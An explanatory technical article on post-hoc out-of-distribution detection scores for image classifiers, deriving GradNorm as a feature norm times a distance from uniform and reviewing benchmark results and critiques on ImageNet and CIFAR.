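# Gradient-norm and residual-based out-of-distribution scores: how GradNorm, ViM and SIRC work and where they fail

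## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs of a kind that a machine-learning model never learned to handle. It matters for image classifiers because they assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, whatever the image shows. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and its true class is on the list. An image whose true class is missing from the list is out-of-distribution (OOD). *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping", although its training data contained nothing to do with crabs. A blurred photograph of a dog is not OOD for a network with a dog class, because its true class is still on the list.

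Some detectors compute a single score for each image from a trained network without changing the network. Three such scores are GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021); ViM, from the paper of that name; and SIRC, from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022). All three did well against the standard baselines in their own papers. But *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested GradNorm and ViM on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and found that both beat the simplest baseline on the easier test sets and lost to it on the harder ones.

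### From an image to a set of probabilities

A classifier network has two parts. The first and much larger part turns the pixels of an image x into a feature vector h, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The second is a single linear layer. For each class i it holds a weight vector wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, and it computes

fᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

or, for all C classes at once, f = Wh + b. These raw class scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

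pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and people commonly read that probability as its confidence.

The formula has no term for "none of the above". The probabilities sum to one over the known classes for every input, and they depend only on the gaps between logits. With three classes, logits of 12, 7 and 7 give the first class a probability of 98.7%, and so do logits of 6, 1 and 1 or −4, −9 and −9. An image that matches every class badly can therefore still get a high probability for one class if it matches that class less badly than the rest.

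The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also proves that overconfidence occurs in one common type of network, whose units output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. From then on each logit changes at its own fixed rate, so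 the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit and the top probability approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights, even if all logits are divided by a constant. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it needs unbounded inputs and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the case for overconfidence on real photographs rests on experiments.

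### Post-hoc scores and their thresholds

A post-hoc score S(x) is a number computed for an image x from a trained network, without retraining the network or changing its predictions. The detector accepts the image if S(x) is at or above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is usually chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of a set of ID images. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can list in advance what a deployed system will encounter. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count among the advantages of post-hoc methods that they are easy to use and work across architectures and training procedures.

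The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The other standard baseline is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

Energy(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

In their paper, "energy" is the negative of this quantity, and they flip the sign so that ID images score higher. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score behaves like a smoothed maximum of the logits. In the example above, the three sets of logits that share an MSP of 98.7% have energy scores of about 12.0, 6.0 and −4.0, because the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax divides out.

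The two scores are closely related:

log MSP(x) = maxᵢ fᵢ − Energy(x)

Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain why MSP falls short. ID images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. In their example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten everyday classes, gave softmax confidences of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. These are too close to tell the images apart, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Both baselines remain in use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD detectors for plant-disease classification, includes an energy score that replaces MSP on an existing trained network.

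For every score below, a higher value means the input is more likely ID. Wang and colleagues define ViM, and the Residual score it builds on, the opposite way, so a high value indicates that an image is OOD. Xia and Bouganis negate Residual when they use it in SIRC.

### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure of a score's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image.

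Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID image has the higher score in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

A score with an AUROC below 50% ranks OOD images above ID images more often than not, so it still carries information, but with the wrong sign. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 40% into 60%, but this rarely solves the problem, because the same score may have the right sign on other data. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) tested a score based on the distance between an image's features and the nearest class average. With the same network, its AUROC was 46.33% on photographs of unfamiliar plants and 72.10% on images of textures. Reversing the sign would improve the first result but lower the second to about 28%, and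 someone who does not know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot tell which sign to use.

The second measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three ID images means accepting all three, so the threshold drops to 0.6. The OOD image scoring 0.7 is then accepted and the one scoring 0.3 is rejected, so FPR95 is 50%.

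Papers also differ on which group counts as positive, which changes the meaning of "false positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, that gives 33%, while the other convention gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if you swap the positive class and also flip the sign of the score.

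By these measures, the baselines perform better than the raw confidences suggest. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on random noise still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was even more confident on the digits. A detector needs a difference in confidence between the two groups, so the absolute level doesn't matter.

AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree. For Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with the energy score cut average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On the texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses only one, near the bottom of the ID scores, so any claim that one score beats another should include the measure used.

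The number of classes in the training data also affects how far a comparison generalizes. Huang and Li trained the same architecture on subsets of ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. MSP had an FPR95 of 17.34% with 50 classes and 76.94% with all 1,000. Good results on a ten-class dataset are therefore weak evidence that a method will work at ImageNet scale.

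The other is the quality of the classifier. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, compared networks' accuracy on their known classes with their AUROC on unseen ones, using MSP and two more elaborate methods, and found a correlation of 0.95 across small benchmarks. A better classifier is a better detector even with a score as simple as MSP, so a gain can be attributed to a new post-hoc score only if that score beats MSP on the same network.

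### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the ImageNet test sets

Some OOD images are harder to detect than others. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes, such as a photo of a breed that a dog-breed classifier wasn't trained on. Far-OOD images are plainly different, such as a page of digits shown to the same classifier. The two kinds are fairly easy to distinguish for small datasets. Yang and colleagues call a test set near-OOD if only the classes are new, and far-OOD if the style of the images has also visibly changed.

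With 1,000 varied training classes, it is harder to judge how closely a test set resembles the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by meaning. Under this rule, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are far-OOD, whereas the earlier version of the benchmark used that label only for textures and two datasets of digits. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition, but it is still informative to compare which scores' performance drops most from far-OOD to near-OOD.

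Eight test sets recur in the ImageNet experiments. The last column gives their place in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| Test set | Images | Contents | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants from 110 classes absent from ImageNet-1K | Far |
| Textures | 5,640 | Patterned surfaces and materials | Far |
| SUN | 10,000 | Scenes in 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg | Not used |
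| Places | 10,000 | Scenes in 50 categories from a second scene database | Not used |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied Flickr photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | Far |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Images of other classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known one | Not used |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, close in meaning to the known ones | Near |
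| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image checked by hand for ImageNet-1K objects | Near |

Huang and Li assembled the first four, and GradNorm's main results come from these. Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O and tested ViM on it, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and a version of Textures without four categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. SSB-hard comes from Vaze and colleagues, who measured how close classes are by counting the steps between them in the tree of word meanings that underlies ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced NINCO in *In or Out?* after finding that several older test sets contained many images of known classes.

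To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from images outside the 1,000 classes and kept those to which a standard ResNet-50 gave high confidence, which selected for images on which MSP fails. Even a DenseNet-121 that played no part in the selection detected them at close to chance level. On the main convolutional network of Wang and colleagues, MSP has an AUROC of 87.92% on iNaturalist and 57.12% on ImageNet-O. A score that uses something other than the softmax starts with an advantage on this dataset, so a large lead there is weaker evidence for the score than the same lead on OpenImage-O.

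### What GradNorm, ViM and SIRC take from the network

Each step from features to probabilities loses information. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, as the energy example showed, and the linear layer discards more. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits, so h can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An image could be very unusual in those directions and still have ordinary logits. MSP uses only the probabilities, and energy uses the logits. GradNorm, ViM and SIRC all combine information from h with the network's output.

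GradNorm measures how far the softmax output is from uniform, takes the gradient of that measure with respect to the last layer's weights, and sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Huang and colleagues show that this sum is the product of the feature norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h) and a factor that depends only on the softmax probabilities.

ViM measures the length of the part of the feature vector h outside the subspace where most of the training features lie. It rescales that length and compares it with the logits as if it were the logit of an extra class. Unlike GradNorm, ViM needs a sample of training images, which it uses to find the subspace.

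SIRC starts from a softmax confidence, either MSP or the negative entropy of the probabilities, and lowers it when a second score suggests that the image is OOD. The second score is either the feature norm used in GradNorm or ViM's residual with the sign reversed, so SIRC computes no gradient. SIRC needs the mean and standard deviation of the second score on ID images, and using the residual also requires computing ViM's subspace from ID data first. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to reject the classifier's mistakes on familiar classes as well as OOD images, whereas GradNorm and ViM target only OOD images.

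## GradNorm on ImageNet: scoring an input by the size of a gradient

A gradient lists, for every weight in a network, how fast some quantity would change if that weight changed slightly. During training, that quantity is the network's error on labelled images, and the training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust the weights. GradNorm computes a gradient for a new image after training, without changing the weights. It uses the size of that gradient as the score and treats a larger score as evidence that the image is ID.

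ODIN, an earlier detector, also computed a gradient, but with respect to the pixels of the image. It used the gradient to alter the image slightly so that the predicted class became more probable, then took the softmax confidence as its score. Huang and colleagues name ODIN as their inspiration, but they use the size of the gradient as the score.

### Three steps from an image to a score

The usual training error needs a label, and a new image has none. GradNorm therefore starts from a quantity that depends only on the network's output: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C, and the softmax output p. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Here it equals

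D = −(1/C) Σⱼ log pⱼ − log C

The second step differentiates D with respect to every weight Wⱼₖ in the last layer, where Wⱼₖ links feature k to class j. The third step adds up the absolute values of all these derivatives, which gives the L1 norm of the gradient:

S(x) = Σⱼ Σₖ |∂D/∂Wⱼₖ|

Huang and colleagues expected this sum to be larger for ID images. An image from a known class should give a prediction concentrated on that class, and they hypothesised that a prediction so far from uniform would give a large gradient. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the same reason, that ID inputs produce more peaked predictions. This reason accounts for only part of the score, because the gradient also depends on the features.

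### The gradient as a product

Huang and colleagues work out the gradient by hand. Writing the probabilities in terms of the logits gives

D = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − (1/C) Σⱼ fⱼ − log C

The first term is the energy score, so D is the energy score minus the average logit and a constant. The derivative of the first term with respect to logit fⱼ is the probability pⱼ, and the derivative of the average logit is 1/C. Therefore

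∂D/∂fⱼ = pⱼ − 1/C

The weight Wⱼₖ affects only logit j, where it multiplies the feature hₖ. The chain rule then gives

∂D/∂Wⱼₖ = (pⱼ − 1/C) · hₖ

Every entry of the gradient is one number from the output times one number from the features, so the sum of absolute values splits into two factors:

S(x) = (Σₖ |hₖ|) · (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|) = U · V / C

U = Σₖ |hₖ| is the feature norm, and V = Σⱼ |1 − C pⱼ| measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Both come from an ordinary forward pass, so a program can compute GradNorm without calculating a gradient. The expectation about peaked predictions concerns only V and gives no reason for U to be larger on ID images, but the score works well only if U is at least not misleading.

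Suppose, for example, that a network has four classes and two features, and an ID image gives h = (2, 1) and p = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Subtracting 1/4 from each probability gives 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying each difference by the two features gives eight gradient entries, which are 1.2 and 0.6 for the first class, and −0.4 and −0.2 for each of the other three. Their absolute values add up to 3.6. The closed form gives the same score, since U is 3 and V is 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 4.8, so S = 3 × 4.8 / 4 = 3.6.

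Now suppose the second feature adds equally to all four logits, so changing it doesn't change the probabilities. An OOD image with h = (2, 2) then gets the same probabilities as the ID image, but U is 4 and the score is 4.8. Any threshold low enough to accept the ID image also accepts this one. MSP would score the two images equally, whereas GradNorm scores the OOD image higher.

GradNorm can also reject a confidently classified OOD image while accepting a less certain ID image, which MSP cannot do, but only if the OOD image's feature norm is small enough. An ID image with the prediction (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) has a V of 2.4, so with U = 3 its score is 1.8. An OOD image with the confident prediction above gets a lower score only if its feature norm is below 1.5.

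### A ceiling on the output factor

V/C has a maximum. Both distributions sum to one, so the amounts by which some probabilities exceed 1/C balance the amounts by which the rest fall short, and V/C is twice the total excess. It is largest when one class has all the probability:

V/C ≤ 2(1 − 1/C)

V/C is at most 1.5 for four classes and 1.998 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The feature norm U has no upper limit, so among very confident predictions, where V/C is nearly constant, the ranking depends almost entirely on U.

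With 1,000 classes, V can also be close to its maximum when the prediction doesn't favour a single class. If the network splits its probability equally between two breeds of dog, V/C is 2(1 − 2/1000) = 1.996. Compared with a prediction that puts all the probability on one breed, MSP falls from 100% to 50%, but V falls by only 0.1%, and a 0.2% difference in feature norm is enough to outweigh that. V depends mostly on whether the prediction is concentrated on a few of the 1,000 classes, and hardly at all on how the probability is divided among those few.

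### The main ImageNet test

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer ResNetv2 from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) family, trained on ImageNet-1K. They resized every test image to 480 × 480 pixels and used the four OOD sets that Huang and Li had assembled. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in per cent. The Mahalanobis score is based on distance to the nearest class average, and the last two columns show the results of using each factor of GradNorm alone as a score.

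| OOD set | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | U alone | V alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.69 / 87.59 | 64.91 / 88.48 | 96.34 / 46.33 | 50.03 / 90.33 | 77.84 / 74.33 | 66.14 / 88.45 |
| SUN | 79.98 / 78.34 | 65.33 / 85.32 | 88.43 / 65.20 | 46.48 / 89.03 | 61.90 / 78.74 | 69.49 / 83.13 |
| Places | 81.44 / 76.76 | 73.02 / 81.37 | 89.75 / 64.46 | 60.86 / 84.82 | 76.42 / 72.75 | 75.95 / 78.98 |
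| Textures | 82.73 / 74.45 | 80.87 / 75.79 | 52.23 / 72.10 | 61.42 / 81.07 | 67.84 / 72.77 | 81.13 / 76.06 |
| Average | 76.96 / 79.29 | 71.03 / 82.74 | 81.69 / 62.02 | 54.70 / 86.31 | 71.00 / 74.65 | 73.18 / 81.66 |

GradNorm beats MSP and energy on all four sets by both measures. Its average FPR95 is 16.33 percentage points below energy's, the best of the other post-hoc scores. Its lead in AUROC is smaller, averaging 3.57 points and falling below two points on iNaturalist. An earlier version of the paper reports an FPR95 improvement of 10.89 points because it also compares GradNorm with Generalized ODIN, which has an average FPR95 of 65.59% but requires retraining the classifier.

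In the last two columns, V alone performed about as well as the energy score. U alone had a lower AUROC than MSP on three of the four sets but was well above chance on all four, so OOD images tended to have shorter feature vectors on this network. Multiplying V by U cut average FPR95 from 73.18% to 54.70%. The largest reductions were 23 points on SUN and nearly 20 on Textures, where V alone was little better than MSP.

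Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a different architecture, DenseNet-121. GradNorm's advantage over energy on this network was mostly at the one threshold used for FPR95. Average FPR95 fell from 51.29% with energy to 41.00% with GradNorm, but average AUROC rose only from 87.30% to 88.07%. On Places, GradNorm had a lower FPR95 than energy (53.92% against 59.98%), but its AUROC was also lower (83.04% against 84.29%).

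### Other targets, layers and norms

The uniform target made a large difference. A more conventional choice would be to treat the predicted class as the correct label and take the gradient of the ordinary training loss. For the last layer, that gives a score of 2(1 − MSP) · U. In the four-class example, the output factor is 0.3 instead of 1.2, and it shrinks towards zero as confidence rises. ID images got smaller gradients under this version, so Huang and colleagues reversed its sign before comparing the two. The ID and OOD scores still overlapped heavily, and FPR95 on SUN was 48.35 points lower with the uniform target. ID images on this network had more confident predictions and longer features. Both make the gradient larger with the uniform target, but with the predicted class as target, higher confidence makes it smaller and works against the effect of longer features, which may explain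 the difference.

Lee and AlRegib had earlier hypothesized the opposite, that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients, and trained a second classifier on gradient sizes from all layers. Huang and colleagues reproduced this method using random noise as the OOD training data. The method's average FPR95 was 70.15%, much worse than GradNorm's 54.70%, but it did better on Textures, with 43.39% against 61.42%.

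GradNorm could use the gradient of any layer. The BiT network has four large blocks of layers before its final layer. The results for each choice, averaged over the four OOD sets, are below.

| Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 73.52 | 74.34 | 71.73 | 65.07 | 69.35 | 54.70 |
| AUROC | 76.41 | 76.63 | 78.11 | 85.11 | 81.14 | 86.31 |

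GradNorm performs best and takes the least compute when it uses the last layer's gradient. The closed form above holds only for that layer, so this version reduces to a feature norm times a distance from uniform.

The choice of norm is less clear-cut. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. Other norms raise each absolute value to a power q, add the results and take the q-th root. Large entries have more influence when q is above 1 and less when it is below 1. With q = 2, average FPR95 rises to 76.83%. As q approaches infinity, only the largest entry counts, and FPR95 reaches 83.56%, worse than MSP. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 does better because it takes information equally from all dimensions.

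Results in the paper's appendix complicate this explanation. With q = 0.8, the average FPR95 is 55.80%, barely worse than with L1, but the results on individual datasets change a lot. On Textures, FPR95 drops from 61.42% to 33.40% and AUROC rises from 81.07% to 92.07%. On iNaturalist, FPR95 rises from 50.03% to 66.25%. L1 has the best average over these four datasets, but a different norm would have done better on a benchmark with more texture images.

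### Temperature

Dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax makes the prediction sharper if T is below 1 and flatter if T is above 1. At T = 0.0625, nearly all predictions are so sharp that V/C is at its maximum, so GradNorm should behave like the feature norm U alone. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They report an average FPR95 of 70.95% and an AUROC of 74.74% at this temperature, compared with 71.00% and 74.65% for U.

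Results also worsen at high temperatures, with FPR95 reaching 70.87% at T = 1,024. For large T, V becomes proportional to the total distance of the logits from their average. The score is then the feature norm times the spread of the logits, which separates ID from OOD images less well than the original score. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the decline to V approaching zero as the softmax flattens, but shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged.

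The default of T = 1 has the best averages by a small margin. At T = 2, average FPR95 is 55.19%. It falls from 46.48% to 41.03% on SUN and from 60.86% to 55.71% on Places, but results on iNaturalist and Textures get worse. Huang and colleagues present GradNorm as free of settings to tune, and T = 1 and the L1 norm do work well together on their four test sets. But they compared settings on the same images they used for the main test, so the comparison does not show that these settings would also be best elsewhere.

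### Larger networks and other weights

GradNorm did worse on the larger BiT networks. In the names below, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width of each layer.

| Measure | 50x1 | 101x1 | 50x3 | 152x2 | 101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 56.91 | 55.84 | 61.74 | 61.76 | 66.20 |
| AUROC | 84.17 | 84.63 | 81.89 | 81.33 | 78.89 |

Width seems to be the main problem. Going from 50 to 101 layers at the standard width slightly improved both measures, while tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised FPR95 by more than ten points. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart, and they recommend GradNorm for networks of moderate size. They do not report MSP or energy results for these networks, so we can't tell from the table whether detection with the larger models was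 harder for every score or only for GradNorm.

The 101x1 network in this table has the same architecture as the one in the main test, but its FPR95 is 55.84% instead of 54.70%, perhaps because the weights differ. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023), which proposes a competing score based only on the softmax probabilities, reports that the weights released with GradNorm were a fine-tuned version of Google's. The fine-tuned network classified 75.19% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 81.30% for Google's official weights. Switching to the official weights raised GradNorm's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 49.41% to 58.34% and lowered its AUROC from 90.45% to 86.13%. On Textures, FPR95 improved slightly, from 58.74% to 55.72%. Vaze and colleagues had found that better classifiers made MSP a better detector on small benchmarks, but here the better classifier did not improve GradNorm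 overall.

Liu, Lochman and Zach also tried two OOD sets that are absent from the GradNorm paper, and scored each factor separately. These are the AUROCs with Google's official weights:

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.90 | 79.76 | 83.05 | 57.16 |
| U alone | 74.67 | 74.30 | 53.97 | 50.54 |
| V alone | 86.66 | 81.27 | 82.51 | 65.64 |
| GradNorm | 86.13 | 83.12 | 70.68 | 53.73 |

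On OpenImage-O, the feature norm is close to useless, and multiplying by it lowers the AUROC of V from 82.51% to 70.68%. GradNorm remains weak with the fine-tuned weights, reaching 73.59% on OpenImage-O while MSP reaches 80.18%. *GEN* attributes GradNorm's occasional poor results to the feature norm, and V's good result on the same images supports that explanation. In the same experiments, GradNorm scored far below chance on some vision transformers.

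GradNorm does better on FPR95. Across these four sets, with the official weights, it averages 71.33%, the lowest of the post-hoc scores that Liu, Lochman and Zach compared, while MSP averages 78.69%. But GradNorm's average AUROC is 73.42%, below MSP's 76.97%.

### A warning in the CIFAR results

An early sign of the same problem appears in a smaller experiment in the supplement to the GradNorm paper. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a much smaller network, on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs instead of ten. They tested four OOD sets: house numbers from SVHN, 32 × 32 pixel crops of LSUN scene photographs, scenes from Places365, and textures. The table shows FPR95.

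| OOD set | Energy, CIFAR-10 | GradNorm, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-100 | GradNorm, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 49.80 | 17.76 | 89.03 | 76.77 |
| LSUN (crop) | 3.86 | 0.23 | 21.90 | 1.12 |
| Places365 | 46.48 | 57.85 | 82.55 | 88.74 |
| Textures | 58.67 | 37.71 | 88.81 | 57.75 |
| Average | 39.70 | 28.39 | 70.57 | 56.10 |

GradNorm performs clearly best on average, and the supplement concludes that it remains competitive. On Places365, it does worse than energy with both training sets. It also has a lower AUROC than MSP there, with 85.20% against 85.99% when the training set is CIFAR-10 and 65.99% against 69.05% when it is CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is also about one point worse than MSP's.

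GradNorm separates the LSUN patches almost perfectly even though they also come from scene photographs, so scene content alone cannot explain the difficulty with Places365. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels cut from a large photograph usually shows a fragment of a surface, which is closer to a texture than to a complete scene. The network may therefore respond to the whole scenes of Places365 more as it does to CIFAR photographs. Huang and colleagues do not give separate results for U and V on CIFAR, so we cannot confirm from their data that the feature norm is responsible.

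GradNorm's failure was much larger with a different network. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 54.90% on near-OOD images and 57.55% on far-OOD images, compared with 88.03% and 90.73% for MSP.

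## Testing whether GradNorm needs gradients

GradNorm treats a large gradient as evidence that an image is ID, while Lee and AlRegib had expected the opposite in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020). Yet Igoe, Chung and colleagues point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) that both methods take the gradient of nearly the same quantity, the mismatch between the softmax output and a uniform target.

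Lee and AlRegib reasoned that most of a deep network's layers extract features, and that in a well-trained network those features already suit ID images, so an input must be unfamiliar if fitting it would require large changes to the weights. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Huang and colleagues reasoned instead from the network's output, which tends to be more peaked for ID images.

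For the last layer, the product formula supports Huang and colleagues' view, because OOD images can have larger gradients only if their predictions are more confident or their feature vectors are longer. No such formula covers the earlier layers, but GradNorm also worked on the BiT network when it used gradients from all layers, though less well than with the last layer alone. Lee and AlRegib's detector did not depend on whether OOD or in-distribution images had larger gradients, because the second classifier they trained could learn which did in each layer.

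The name GradNorm can now mean either score. In the Python library pytorch-ood, the detector named GradNorm is a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm* sums the squares of all gradient entries across every layer, and a higher total indicates that the input is OOD. Its loss is −Σⱼ log pⱼ, which is C times the original GradNorm's KL divergence plus a constant. Both scores therefore use gradients of the same quantity, up to a constant factor, but a larger gradient indicates an ID input in the original GradNorm. The documentation warns that the simplified score tends towards an AUROC of 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex. It also suggests restricting the gradient to the last layer to save computation. That would make the score proportional to the squared length of h times the squared distance of p from uniform, so images with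 confident predictions and long feature vectors would get the highest OOD scores.

The pytorch-ood library also implements Huang and colleagues' score, under the name GradNormKL, with the sign flipped so that higher means OOD. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* uses all layers by default, and its loss has a term that the KL divergence lacks, so its results may not match the published ones.

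### Total variation distance and ExGrad

Igoe and colleagues recognised GradNorm's output factor as a standard quantity. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the network's output and the uniform distribution give to any set of classes. In the earlier four-class example, the network gave the first class 85% and the uniform distribution gives it 25%, so the distance is 0.6. V/C is twice this distance, so GradNorm is 2 · U · TV. Computing this formula doesn't require a gradient, but starting from the gradient might still have led Huang and colleagues to an unusually good formula. Igoe and colleagues tested that possibility by deriving other scores from gradients and by multiplying the feature norm by other output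 scores.

Their main rival score, ExGrad, replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction. It treats each class k in turn as the correct label and computes the L1 norm of the gradient of log pₖ. It then averages these norms, weighting each class by its probability. For the last layer, the derivative of log pₖ is 1 − pₖ for logit k and −pⱼ for every other logit. The absolute values add up to 2(1 − pₖ), so the weighted average is

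ExGrad(x) = 2U Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The sum is small when one class has nearly all the probability. It is 0.27 for the prediction (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.63 for (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). A low ExGrad therefore indicates an ID image. But on networks where ID images have longer feature vectors than OOD images, such as BiT, the feature norm raises the ExGrad of ID images while the output factor lowers it.

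Averaging the gradients before taking the norm gives exactly zero for every image, because Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ is the gradient of Σₖ pₖ, which is always one. Igoe and colleagues list this version among the scores they tested and report an average AUROC of 74.1% for the last layer. If their code follows the formula, that figure can come only from rounding errors, and a moderately good AUROC on their small datasets would then be weak evidence that a score works.

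### Small datasets and ImageNet

For the small-scale test, Igoe and colleagues used publicly available classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset served as ID in turn, with the other two as OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with GradNorm and ExGrad computed from the last layer.

| ID | OOD | MSP | Energy | V alone | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
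| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.4 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.3 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.3 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| Average | | 93.2 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 92.5 |

V alone has the best average, and multiplying it by the feature norm makes it worse on five of the six pairs. The exception is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the feature norm raises AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. With SVHN as ID and MNIST as OOD, GradNorm falls almost eight points below MSP. Six pairs from three networks are too few to rank V against MSP, which differ by 0.3 points, but they show that the feature norm can lower AUROC even on easy tasks.

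On ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues used the same architecture, OOD sets and code base as Huang and colleagues, and here the feature norm helps:

| OOD set | V alone | GradNorm | Energy | U × energy | U × MSP | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.5 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 76.9 |
| SUN | 83.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 66.6 |
| Places | 78.9 | 84.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 68.9 |
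| Textures | 76.1 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 77.8 | 65.1 |
| Average | 81.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 82.1 | 69.4 |

The feature norm improves V, energy and MSP on all four sets, and its product with energy beats GradNorm on each set. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines information from the features and the output, and that the gradient has no special role.

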